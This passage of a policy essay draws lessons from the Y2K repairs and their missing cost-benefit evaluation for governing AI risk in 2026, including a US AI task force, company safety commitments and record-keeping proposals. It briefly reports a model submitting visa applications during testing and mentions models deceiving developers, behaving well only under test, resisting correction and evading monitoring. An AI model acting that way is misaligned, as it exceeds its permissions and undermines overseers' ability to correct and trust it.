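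Britain organised the work differently. According to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999), a group of ministers coordinated action across government and the national infrastructure. The Cabinet Office, a central department, supported the ministers, led the monitoring of progress and worked with the government-sponsored company Action 2000. The Spectator (2019), citing a report written afterwards, gives the cost as £380 million for central government, £200 million for local government and £350 million for the health service.

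Chris Bellamy, who reviewed Quigley's book, read it as an account of governments that overreacted but may also have prevented a disaster. Quigley's *Planning for the Worst, Bringing Out the Best* (2008) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Federal Aviation Administration. Planning for the worst case made people study dependencies between their systems that they might not otherwise have understood. It could also lead them to reject reasonable attempts to moderate the work and to ignore other uses for the money and staff. The Air Force review board was one such attempt to moderate the work.

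### What voters reward

Research on natural disasters suggests that voters give politicians little reason to prepare for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used data from 1988 to 2004 to compare county results in American presidential elections with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the President's party by about half a percentage point on average. Voters did not reward spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of it prevented an estimated $15 of future damage.

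Between 1985 and 2010, 3 per cent of federal disaster spending went on preparedness and the rest on relief, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021). The research it describes found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages or misunderstand them, not because they lack experience of disasters.

Later work disputes the idea that voters don't care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for it. Both findings could be true. Voters may value preparedness when they think about it but seldom hear that a particular politician funded it, whereas they easily notice a relief payment.

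This research predicts that governments will spend too little on prevention, whereas Quiggin thinks they spent far too much on Y2K. Y2K was probably different because people could more easily assign blame for a failure. A hurricane has no fixed date, and an official who neglects flood defences may have left office long before the flood. By 1998 everybody in charge of a computer system knew about Y2K and its date, so a failure would have had an obvious culprit. Davison and his colleague John Phillimore also argue that political systems handle a single dated event better than a long-running problem such as climate change.

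Y2K seems to have changed from the first kind of problem to the second. When Peter de Jager raised it in 1978, his manager could safely leave it to a successor, but twenty years later managers no longer could. This would explain why the problem received too little attention when standard four-digit dates would have been cheap, and possibly too much by the time staff were checking refrigerators.

### What passed for an evaluation

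The Council's final report was about 30 pages long, excluding appendices. It mostly summarized the Council's work, but it also listed minor failures and briefly answered the charge that people had overstated the danger. The Council issued it on 29 March 2000, when most of the failures Gartner had forecast for that year were still to come.

Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion across its whole economy preparing for the year 2000. Quiggin found only a 17-page official report and a press release, neither of which compared costs with benefits. His later article mentions a five-page report in which the Australian Senate judged the money well spent. Quiggin suspected that the A$12 billion estimate was too high, because the national government's own programme cost about A$544 million.

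When a member of parliament asked what assessment the British government had made of its programme, Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, answered that it had been "an outstanding success" (Hansard, 2000). The same day, she published *Modernising Government in Action*, a UK Government paper on the programme's benefits and lessons. Its foreword said that the government had achieved its objective of "no material disruption", which it would also have done if there had been no danger.

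GAO carried out a retrospective evaluation in 2000, as the National Academies point out. It mainly examined how agencies had managed the work. The research organisation RAND then studied whether the "massive and costly" repairs had been justified, but it was also looking for lessons for research on protecting infrastructure (Mussington 2002, *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*). Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin still saw no serious evaluation of the costs and benefits.

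Hardly anyone in power had a reason to ask for an evaluation. Officials who had authorised the spending had nothing to gain from one, and stood to lose if it found waste. In the United States both parties had voted for the money, so neither could use the findings against the other. Quiggin thinks there is usually little demand for evaluation when a policy has had no organised opposition.

### What a real evaluation would have needed

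An evaluator would have had to estimate how many unrepaired systems would have failed and how much damage the failures would have done. Some of the evidence already existed. Quiggin's blog post *An echo of Y2K* (John Q 2009) complained that governments had made their big decisions on anecdotes and consultants' reports, and programmers replied in the comments with their own examples. One who had worked for a grocery company said that its test systems could not produce purchase orders or invoices once staff set the clocks forward. Another said that the one part of their organisation that had refused to cooperate broke down on New Year's Day, causing serious problems for several days. These accounts are unverified, but an evaluator with access to the organisations could have checked them and collected hundreds more.

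Tests on old software would have been more systematic. Agencies could have kept unrepaired copies of a random sample of their programs and run them on separate computers with the date set to 2000. This would have endangered nobody, and it could have been done after the rollover, when programmers had more time. For minor systems, agencies could even have left a random sample unrepaired and in use. If 10 out of 500 such systems had failed, the estimated failure rate for similar systems would have been about 2 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. At that rate, repairing systems only after they failed would have been cheaper wherever a failure cost less than about 50 times as much as an early repair.

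To work out the cost of Y2K preparation, an evaluator would also have had to separate repairs from replacements that organisations were going to buy anyway, and count the projects they postponed. The work also had benefits unrelated to dates, and an evaluation finished in the spring of 2000 would have missed at least one of them. MIT News' *Y2K readiness helped NYC on 9/11* reported that Rae Zimmerman of New York University credited backup systems built for Y2K with helping the city's computing recover quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

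A proper evaluation of the Year 2000 repairs depended largely on decisions made before the rollover. Once programmers had overwritten the old code and gone back to their usual jobs, it was much harder to find out what would have happened without the repairs.

### An official sceptic and a required evaluation

Quiggin suggests relying less on lawsuits to control risk and proposes two changes to how governments make decisions. The first is to appoint someone to argue against the consensus, modeled on the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Quiggin notes that Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined, and infers that the office had been a real obstacle. But a pope who wanted more saints had reason both to abolish the office and to approve more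 candidates, so the increase doesn't show how much of an obstacle the office was.

An official sceptic would remove the main problem Quiggin describes, since nobody could blame a person for raising doubts when that was their job. The post might create the opposite problem if its holder faced no consequences for wrongly dismissing a risk to a payroll system. In 1998 the sceptic would also have had little evidence about embedded chips, so the most useful thing they could have done was probably to insist that agencies and companies pool their test results early.

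The second proposal is to require an evaluation afterwards. This could save money on the programme it examined only if officials expected it in advance and believed that a finding of waste would hurt them. Culbertson saw such expectations quickly change behaviour in British Columbia. When the deputy to the Premier asked ministry heads which programmes were mission-critical, they named a great many, perhaps hoping for new equipment. Several tried to take systems off the list after learning that it would decide whose progress the government published. A required evaluation could make officials equally careful about what they asked to repair, but it could also tempt them to leave out risky systems.

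Quiggin thinks the two remedies would probably not have prevented excessive spending on Y2K, but might have reduced it and moved some of the money to general disaster preparedness. The required evaluation seems the more useful of the two, mainly because agencies that knew about it in advance would have had a reason to keep the old code and the test results.

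## How far Y2K resembles the risks of advanced AI

Nobody properly evaluated the Y2K repairs, so people can cite them in support of opposite conclusions. They now do this in arguments about AI.

### What people use the comparison to argue

Some commentators cite Y2K as a false alarm and say that AI is another. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the date fault was real but says that commercial interests inflated the fear of it, and that executives now use fear of AI to justify investment, layoffs and deregulation. Smith (2026) makes the comparison in the headline of a Real Clear Wire commentary, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, but a line below it says that the nation needs to modernise safely. Noll (2026), in *Do I Worry about AI?*, lists Y2K with virtual reality and the metaverse among the things that "were all to change everything". The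 psychologist Steven Pinker earlier called some modern threats a new version of the Y2K bug, according to *Harvard psychologist* in Becker's Hospital Review.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues more broadly that AI is the latest in a long line of false alarms, though he does not mention Y2K. His examples begin with the fear after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and include Hans Morgenthau's warning in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, and later alarm over Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller points out that people who now give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say they were 90 per cent right if humanity survives.

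Nobody could judge a 10 per cent forecast from one quiet decade, and Mueller's list of about nine false alarms can't rule out a 10 per cent risk either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that has not happened in *n* trials, gives 1/(*n* + 2). For nine alarms, it puts the chance that the next one is justified at 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which is close to the figure Mueller ridicules. This is not an estimate of the danger from AI, because the rule treats the alarms as separate trials and several of them concerned the same feared world war. The list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile it.

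Mueller also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If so, people may have prevented some of these catastrophes by taking the warnings seriously.

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Y2K in the opposite way. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend.) The post describes Y2K as a catastrophe that people averted through early warnings and international cooperation, and expresses hope that they will do the same for AI. It takes its facts from Thomas's lecture, including the poorly supported claim of 15 reactor shutdowns.

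The post is more useful in explaining why the response to Y2K went better than the response to COVID-19. It points to the lack of an adversary, the definite end date and the clock tests. A commenter added that organisations had about three years to do a one-time job. In March 2020, governments had about three weeks to choose COVID-19 measures that people then had to follow indefinitely.

The false-alarm argument assumes that people overstated the Y2K danger, and the success argument assumes that they averted it. The evidence suggests that people overstated the danger from embedded chips, but that the danger to large payment systems was real. Anyone who cites Y2K as a precedent for AI therefore has to explain which of these cases AI resembles. A view of Y2K also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. The column *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* accepts that the expected havoc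 never came in 2000, yet treats AI as a real crisis.

Loeb thinks people met the Y2K challenge successfully, but draws a lesson from it that depends little on whether they did. By the 1990s, even people who never used a computer relied on computers hidden in power, telephone and banking systems, and on choices that programmers had made decades earlier. The search for date faults revealed this dependence, whether or not the faults would have caused a disaster. Companies are now building AI into the same industries, so people who refuse to use it may come to depend on it anyway. Loeb asks which harmless-looking technical standards of today will cause trouble in thirty years, and worries that talk of doomsday distracts from such questions. But Y2K gives no reason to think that AI poses only ordinary dangers.

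### The features compared

Y2K is fairly similar to the security flaws that AI finds in bulk in existing software and to faults in AI systems that run parts of the infrastructure. It is much less similar to misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, or to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it.

| Feature | Y2K | Software flaws | AI in infrastructure | Misuse | Loss of control |
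|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agreed cause | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Known cure | Yes | Yes, for each flaw | Partly | Partly | No |
| Fix is testable | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Owner gains from fixing | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Often not | Disputed |
| Adversary | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Possibly the system |
| Reversible damage | Mostly | Often | Mostly | Not always | Perhaps not |
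| Hazard grows during the work | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software flaws became urgent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser Anthropic tested, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Mogull, an analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, called this a "Y2K-level moment" that needed national resources.

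### Deadline, cause and cure

Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, also compares the flaws to Y2K, but notes that this time "we don't know what date the new millennium starts". That date is when attackers get a model as good as the defenders'. Security researchers partly make up for this uncertainty by setting their own deadlines. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, they usually keep a new flaw private for about 90 days to give the software's maintainers time to correct it.

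The other AI risks have no date either. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, complains that AI risk is always "five years away". A forecast can't replace a deadline, because an official who wants to delay can dispute the forecast. The Y2K date was fixed, so nobody could defend the Transportation Department's plan to start using its repaired systems in January 2000.

AI in infrastructure could still cause simultaneous failures, as in Y2K. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* warns that when many applications use the same model, a weakness in the model exposes all of them. It compares this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

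A software flaw usually has as clear a cause as a date fault, and it is fixed with a patch, a corrected version of the code. But as Mogull points out, somebody still has to install the patch. Many organisations can't do this quickly or don't know what software they are running, and hardly anyone updates a home router. This part of the problem most resembles Y2K, when owners had to find and list their systems before they could repair them. Computer Weekly reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a "forced correction" of faults that the industry has put off fixing, and has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

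Misuse of AI has a clear cause but no complete fix. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a model can't reliably refuse harmful requests, because the harm depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The essay recommends relying more on defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons. These defences can reduce the harm, but the work will never be complete.

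People disagree about whether losing control of advanced AI is a real danger. Bryan remarks that a senator could understand that a computer would read 2000 as 1900, but would find it much harder to follow how an AI system might deceive its developers. There is also no fix for AI equivalent to widening a date field.

### Testing

Setting a computer's clock forward reproduced the main condition of the year 2000, and an ordinary program behaved the same way whether the date was real or not. Reported software flaws are nearly as easy to check. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Anthropic's model had reported in open-source software and found that more than 90 per cent were real.

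AI in infrastructure is harder to test because it operates in conditions its developers did not foresee. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests relied on information that would not exist when doctors needed the prediction. As with the Down's syndrome screening in Sheffield, the wrong results looked plausible.

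A system that might escape control is also harder to test, because it could behave well in tests and badly once it had enough power. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but treats this as an engineering problem and predicts that advances in AI will also improve detection. That may be right, but until detection is reliable, passing a safety test is much weaker evidence than passing a clock test.

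### Incentives and adversaries

An organisation that ignored its date faults would usually suffer from them itself, but many open-source maintainers are unpaid, and the damage from a flaw in their software falls largely on its users. Dash adds that poor AI-written contributions already overwhelm maintainers, and expects some maintainers to give up their projects.

AI developers have mixed incentives. Nobody wanted two-digit dates to break banking software, as Bryan notes, but companies are making AI more powerful and autonomous on purpose. A precaution that limits its power or autonomy therefore takes away something customers want.

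*AI as Normal Technology* argues that companies have more reason to prevent a harm when people can trace it to its source. A car maker's reputation suffers after a crash caused by a defect, but researchers still dispute what harm social media does. By this reasoning, an AI system that controls a power station is closer to Y2K than one that slowly misinforms its users.

Y2K repairs lasted because no adversary was trying to defeat them. With AI, attackers can search the same code with the same kinds of model as defenders, and when defenders close one flaw, attackers can look for another. But preparation can still work. Mogull reports that Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, but could not exploit any of them remotely after several thousand scans. Years of added protections had contained them. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security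 agency, likewise says that effective security controls remain the best defence.

With loss of control, the system that needs correcting might itself resist the correction. No Y2K programmer had that problem.

### Reversibility and growth

Staff repaired most of the reported failures of January 2000 within hours or days. Many systems could also be repaired after a cyberattack, but stolen data could not be made secret again. A biological weapon made with the help of AI could kill people before anyone identified the cause, and in the worst forms of loss of control over AI, nobody would be able to make repairs.

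The number of date faults also stayed roughly fixed once organisations stopped adding new ones, whereas the number of known software flaws is growing much faster than maintainers can fix them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Five months into Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted about 2,545 reported flaws and 202 fixes. Between those two counts, about nine flaws were reported for every one fixed.

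As with the federal compliance percentage, the fix rate depends on what is counted. The 202 fixes are 8 per cent of the reported flaws but less than 1 per cent of the project's 26,153 findings, most of which had not yet reached a maintainer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details. Most of these flaws existed long before AI found them, but the danger is growing because more people can now find and exploit them.

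Misuse and loss of control could also become more dangerous while people work on defences, because developers keep making models more capable. By contrast, a Y2K date fault was no more powerful in 1999 than in 1997.

### When fix on failure is defensible for AI

*AI as Normal Technology* argues in detail for a policy close to fix on failure. It expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. It also argues that the risks are hard to identify before people use a system. It therefore recommends resilience, the capacity to deal with harm and keep functioning. For example, after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic halts.

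To build resilience, the essay also recommends early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for infrastructure. These measures resemble the contingency plans and drills that utilities prepared for Y2K, and people who expect a catastrophe can support them too.

Fix on failure is defensible when someone will notice the failure quickly, the damage will be limited, and the operator can switch the system off or return to the old method. A New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law was embarrassing, but people noticed and the city could correct it. The sepsis tool does not meet the first condition, because a patient whose sepsis it misses may look healthy until it is too late. A hospital that relied on such a tool would need independent checks from the start.

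The obvious objection to the essay is that some failures cannot be repaired. The earlier comparison of a shop till with a payment system assumed that an owner who waited could still repair the fault later. If repair is impossible, the damage continues and nobody can use the lesson next time. Resilience might limit the damage, but only through defences built beforehand.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. It compares this to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements ruled it out. But the reassuring test results on embedded chips came after American organisations had spent most of their Y2K money, and research on AI could also come too late, after people had prepared too much or too little.

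The essay also argues that organisations will not give an AI system important powers until it has proved reliable in smaller tasks. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be returned to its designers. This argument is more reassuring about clumsy systems than about a system that behaves well until it has power, and it depends on organisations being patient enough to wait for proof of reliability.

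Software flaws already test the essay's predictions. According to Mogull, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in one Firefox test, where an earlier Anthropic model had produced two. Attackers can use such an ability without waiting for companies to reorganise. According to the essay, automated searches for flaws should favour defenders, because they can repair their own systems first. The backlog of patches shows that this advantage depends on how quickly they make those repairs.

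The essay rejects attempts to weigh AI risks by multiplying probabilities and costs, because estimates of the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. The disagreement matters less for cheap precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that estimates of its probability range from 0.01 to 10 per cent. A $500 million precaution that would certainly prevent it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.005 per cent, so everyone whose estimate falls in that range should support it. An equally effective precaution costing $100 billion, about what the United States spent on Y2K, is worthwhile only above 1 per cent, so whether to support it depends on which estimate is right.

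The calculation also assumes that the precaution does no harm. *AI as Normal Technology* disputes this for licences and export controls on powerful AI, arguing that they would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. It favours spreading AI widely, including by letting developers publish their models for anyone to run. It concedes that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advises governments to be ready to change course. But unlike a reporting rule, which a government can repeal, a published model can't be recalled once people have copied it.

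## What the Council's design offers an AI risk office

People who disagree about the danger from AI can still agree on cheap precautions such as incident reporting and early warning, but somebody has to run them. In the United States, that job now belongs mainly to a task force that President Donald Trump announced in October 2026 without an AI disaster having prompted it.

### Who is responsible in December 2026

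The government calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At a meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The window closes around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force asked the President's science advisers for a report on risks to computer security and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use research, and risks in controlling the models.

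The Force also looks after the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates until the companies met the Force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they then agreed:

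| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team inside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

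The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways".

An earlier executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

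The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test AI models. In December 2026 the Institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor. Both bodies are more like the independent reviewers who rechecked Y2K repairs than like the Council, because neither exists to make other departments act. Britain's nearest equivalent to the Council is a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham is to chair.

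### Comparison with the Council

| | The Council | The Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Named head | Koskinen, whose only job was Y2K | Clayton, who also runs national intelligence |
| Access to the top | Chair was an Assistant to the President and reported to him quarterly | The Vice President is a member |
| Power over agencies | Oversight, with members who could commit their agencies' resources | Unclear |
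| Sector groups | More than 25 | One working group, on the Accord |
| Protected information sharing | A law, eight months after the Council began | A reporting system is planned; its legal protection is unclear |
| Public progress reports | Four assessments of industry, besides OMB's quarterly reports on agencies | Dates published; no regular schedule announced so far |

The Force's members are more senior than the Council's were, but they have more to do. GAO attributed much of the government's success on Y2K to leadership that gave the problem "undivided attention", and a Director of National Intelligence can't give AI that. This weakness is greater in Burnham's committee. A prime minister can settle a dispute between departments in one meeting, but is unlikely to spend a morning each month with the department furthest behind, as Koskinen did. Either body could fix this by appointing a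 full-time deputy with the same access.

It is also unclear whether the British committee will have sector groups, a protected channel for companies or a schedule of public reports. The two testing institutes can publish their findings but depend on developers for much of their access.

The Force's main audience so far is the AI developers, who are few, so it doesn't yet face the Council's problem of surveying 3,000 electricity distributors. It will face that problem with the organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and utilities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force plans to reach out to infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Such consultation collects opinions, whereas a Council working group collected figures from named organisations every month or quarter and had a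 trade association to chase those that did not answer.

The missing legal protection may matter soonest. In October the Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model prompted this by submitting visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The Force's leaders also said they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

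A threat works when the government is likely to find out anyway, as the State Department did with its visa forms. But most odd AI behaviour happens in a company's tests, where only the company sees it. A company that reports such an incident gives evidence to anyone who later sues and gives its competitors something to use against it. The Y2K disclosure law addressed much the same fear with limited success, since companies still withheld a good deal. A similar law for AI could stop courts from using an incident report as evidence while leaving the company liable for any harm the incident caused.

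AI developers will also be nervous about public reporting. Government Executive says the oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40 per cent finished would cause a panic. Koskinen replied that publishing the low figure early would lead people to believe a better one later. An AI office that waits for good results before it starts publishing would lose this credibility.

### Whether it takes a disaster

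*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper published in March 2026 by the London research institute Chatham House, casts doubt on all such offices. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that "durable governance regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone". They point out that international nuclear safety rules followed the Chernobyl accident, and that stricter rules for banks followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. Experts had long understood both risks, but governments agreed to act only after the failures. The paper advises governments to prepare treaties, technical tools and institutions now so that they can use the opening when a crisis creates one.

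The Council is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It began before Y2K had done serious harm, but the paper is mainly about lasting international rules, and the Council was national and closed after two years. Its closest international relative, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, had no authority over anyone and lasted about a year. The Council does show that foresight can produce a temporary national body that gets many organisations to cooperate.

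The fixed date explains part of this, but officials began to act on it only when it fell within their own time in office. A substitute for it would therefore have to be soon as well as definite.

Y2K had other advantages. The online version of the paper's third chapter, from Chatham House, lists four features of crises that tend to lead to lasting reform: a problem nobody can deny, harm that falls on all the major powers alike, a field in which people already trust the experts, and existing bodies that can coordinate. Y2K came close to having all four before anything broke. Clock tests made the fault hard to deny, every country faced the same date, engineers agreed on the cause, and the trade associations already existed. With AI, the experts disagree about the worst risks, and the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems.

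One of the chapter's cases suggests that a known date helps an institution prepare for a risk. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It used a known flaw that had a fairly simple fix, yet it disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. The same health service had spent about £350 million preparing for 2000, according to the estimate The Spectator cited. Both faults could be fixed, but only the Year 2000 fault had a known date. This is a single comparison, and the health service also had a government-wide programme behind it in 1999, so the date can't explain all of the difference.

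All three cases the paper studies in detail are crises, which is reasonable for a paper about responding to crises. But these cases can't show how often governments act without a crisis, and risks that people dealt with early seldom become case studies.

### What could stand in for the deadline

The simplest substitute for a fixed deadline like January 1, 2000 is a date that somebody chooses. OMB chose March 1999 as the Y2K deadline for federal agencies, and they had most of their critical systems ready by then. However, the agencies also faced the real deadline in January, and those that fell behind risked their budgets for other computer projects.

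The main strength of the Accord's dates is that they are close, so the executives who agreed to them will probably still be in their posts on 31 January. It is unclear what happens to a company that misses a date. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", which may mean that there are no consequences.

The dates also concern arrangements more than results. All six companies could score 100 per cent by hiring an auditor, writing their standards and holding a board meeting, before an auditor had examined any model. The next set of dates should be harder to meet without real progress, and should cover when each auditor will report, when the company will answer the findings, and when somebody outside the company will check the answer. The board committee could also meet more than once. Koskinen used to tell governors and company presidents that they didn't have to understand Y2K. They only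 had to ask at every senior meeting how the work was going, because their staff would then want to have some progress to report.

A second substitute, which the June order uses, is a capability threshold, a level of performance at which some precaution begins. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cyber security agency and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, and the NSA will use it to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers can ask in advance whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify.

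A threshold follows the hazard more closely than a date does. If progress stalls, no one has to take precautions that aren't needed yet, and if progress is fast, the precautions start early. But a threshold gives less warning. Y2K managers knew how many months they had left, whereas a new model may pass a threshold between one test and the next. Anthropic's models went from two working attacks to 181 in the same Firefox test. If an office had set one threshold at 20 attacks to start planning and another at 100 to require the precautions, the same model would have crossed both on the same day. Offices therefore need to have their plans ready before the lower threshold is reached, and to test models during training as well as at the end.

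Thresholds also work better when the consequence is automatic. After the financial crisis, regulators began scoring the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a set level faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, without an official having to argue for it first. The June order is looser, because the NSA tells developers about a classification "as appropriate" and early access remains voluntary.

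Secrecy is another difficulty. There is good reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But if the threshold and the results are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the government has moved the threshold. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold, the number of models that have passed it, and what happened next.

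### A temporary body for a risk without an end

The Council could close because the Y2K problem ended. AI has no date like 1 January 2000 after which everyone can see whether the work is done.

A temporary body has advantages. Agencies lend it good people more willingly when they know they will get them back, and it has less reason to look for new dangers to justify itself. But the Force may close too soon even for its own programme. Its 120 days end about 12 days after the Accord's last date. By then the auditors will have had at most a few weeks to work, unless a company hired them early, and the Force may not learn what they found. The charter may allow it to continue, but this is not clear from the announcements.

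An office created by a president's order can also disappear when policy changes. When Trump signed the June order, Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year", as Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reported. He said parts of the new order repeated proposals in the previous administration's 2023 order. Warner is a political opponent, but if he is even partly right, the government paid for some of the same work twice.

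A reasonable compromise is a small permanent office with temporary teams. The office would keep the incident log, the forecasts and the industry contacts, which lose the most value when staff disperse. Each team would work on one hazard and close on a set date unless someone outside the team agreed to extend it. Chatham House's cases support making the office permanent, since governments responded best where institutions and monitoring already existed. The office would need its own staff and funding. The Chief Information Officers Council, which outlived the Y2K effort, had neither, and at least one participant in GAO's review meeting thought it should have them.

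### What to record from the first day

After 2000, nobody could establish how much of the Y2K spending had been worthwhile, mostly because nobody had kept the evidence. An AI office will probably end up in the same position, with some quiet years and disagreement about why they were quiet. It can cheaply reduce that uncertainty, though not remove it, if it starts keeping evidence early.

An AI risk office should write down what it expects to happen, with numbers and dates, before it spends the money. A forecast of 20 incidents next year is more useful than a forecast that "serious disruption is possible", because only the first can turn out to be wrong. The office should give separate forecasts with and without its precautions, since the public is paying for the difference.

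The office should then log faults and near misses, which are incidents that could have done harm but did not. An entry for the visa applications, for example, would record what the model did, which safeguard failed, who noticed and how long that took. The log also has to count the tests that found nothing. Kraft reported three faulty controllers, and readers can judge that number only because the company also reported that it had tested 832. OMB, GAO and the agencies' technology chiefs gave federal agencies standard terms for Y2K, and GAO found that this made the agencies' work easier to evaluate. AI companies would similarly have to agree on what counts as an incident before anyone could add up their figures.

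Comparison groups give the best evidence of whether a precaution works. If an office plans to introduce a new check in ten hospital systems but can manage only five this year, it can choose the first five by lottery and compare them with the other five. It would be wrong to leave a group unprotected for an experiment if the hazard could kill people before anyone intervened. In that case, the office can sometimes run the comparison in a simulation.

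An official sceptic of the kind Quiggin proposed would fit this system well. If the sceptic had to record forecasts alongside the office's, everybody could see later whose were closer, so wrongly dismissing a danger would damage the sceptic's reputation.

The office also needs a rule for spending less when a danger turns out to be smaller than expected, as happened with embedded chips. For example, if new tests push the estimated benefit of a precaution below its cost for two quarters running, the office might stop extending it and move the money elsewhere. The rule should also provide for spending more when a danger turns out to be larger than expected. It should be written at the start, because agreeing on it is much easier before anyone has a programme to defend.

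Somebody independent has to carry out the evaluation, and the office should set aside the money for it at the start. Developers should also keep copies of old models, protected from theft, so that the evaluators can test them again years later.

### An example: models that act on outside systems

The record below concerns a single hazard, the one behind the visa incident. The figures are illustrative.

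| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model in testing tries to act on an outside computer system without permission |
| Office's forecast | 4 attempts per 1,000 test runs; 20% chance of an incident costing over $10 million this year |
| Sceptic's forecast | 1 attempt per 1,000 test runs; 2% chance of such an incident |
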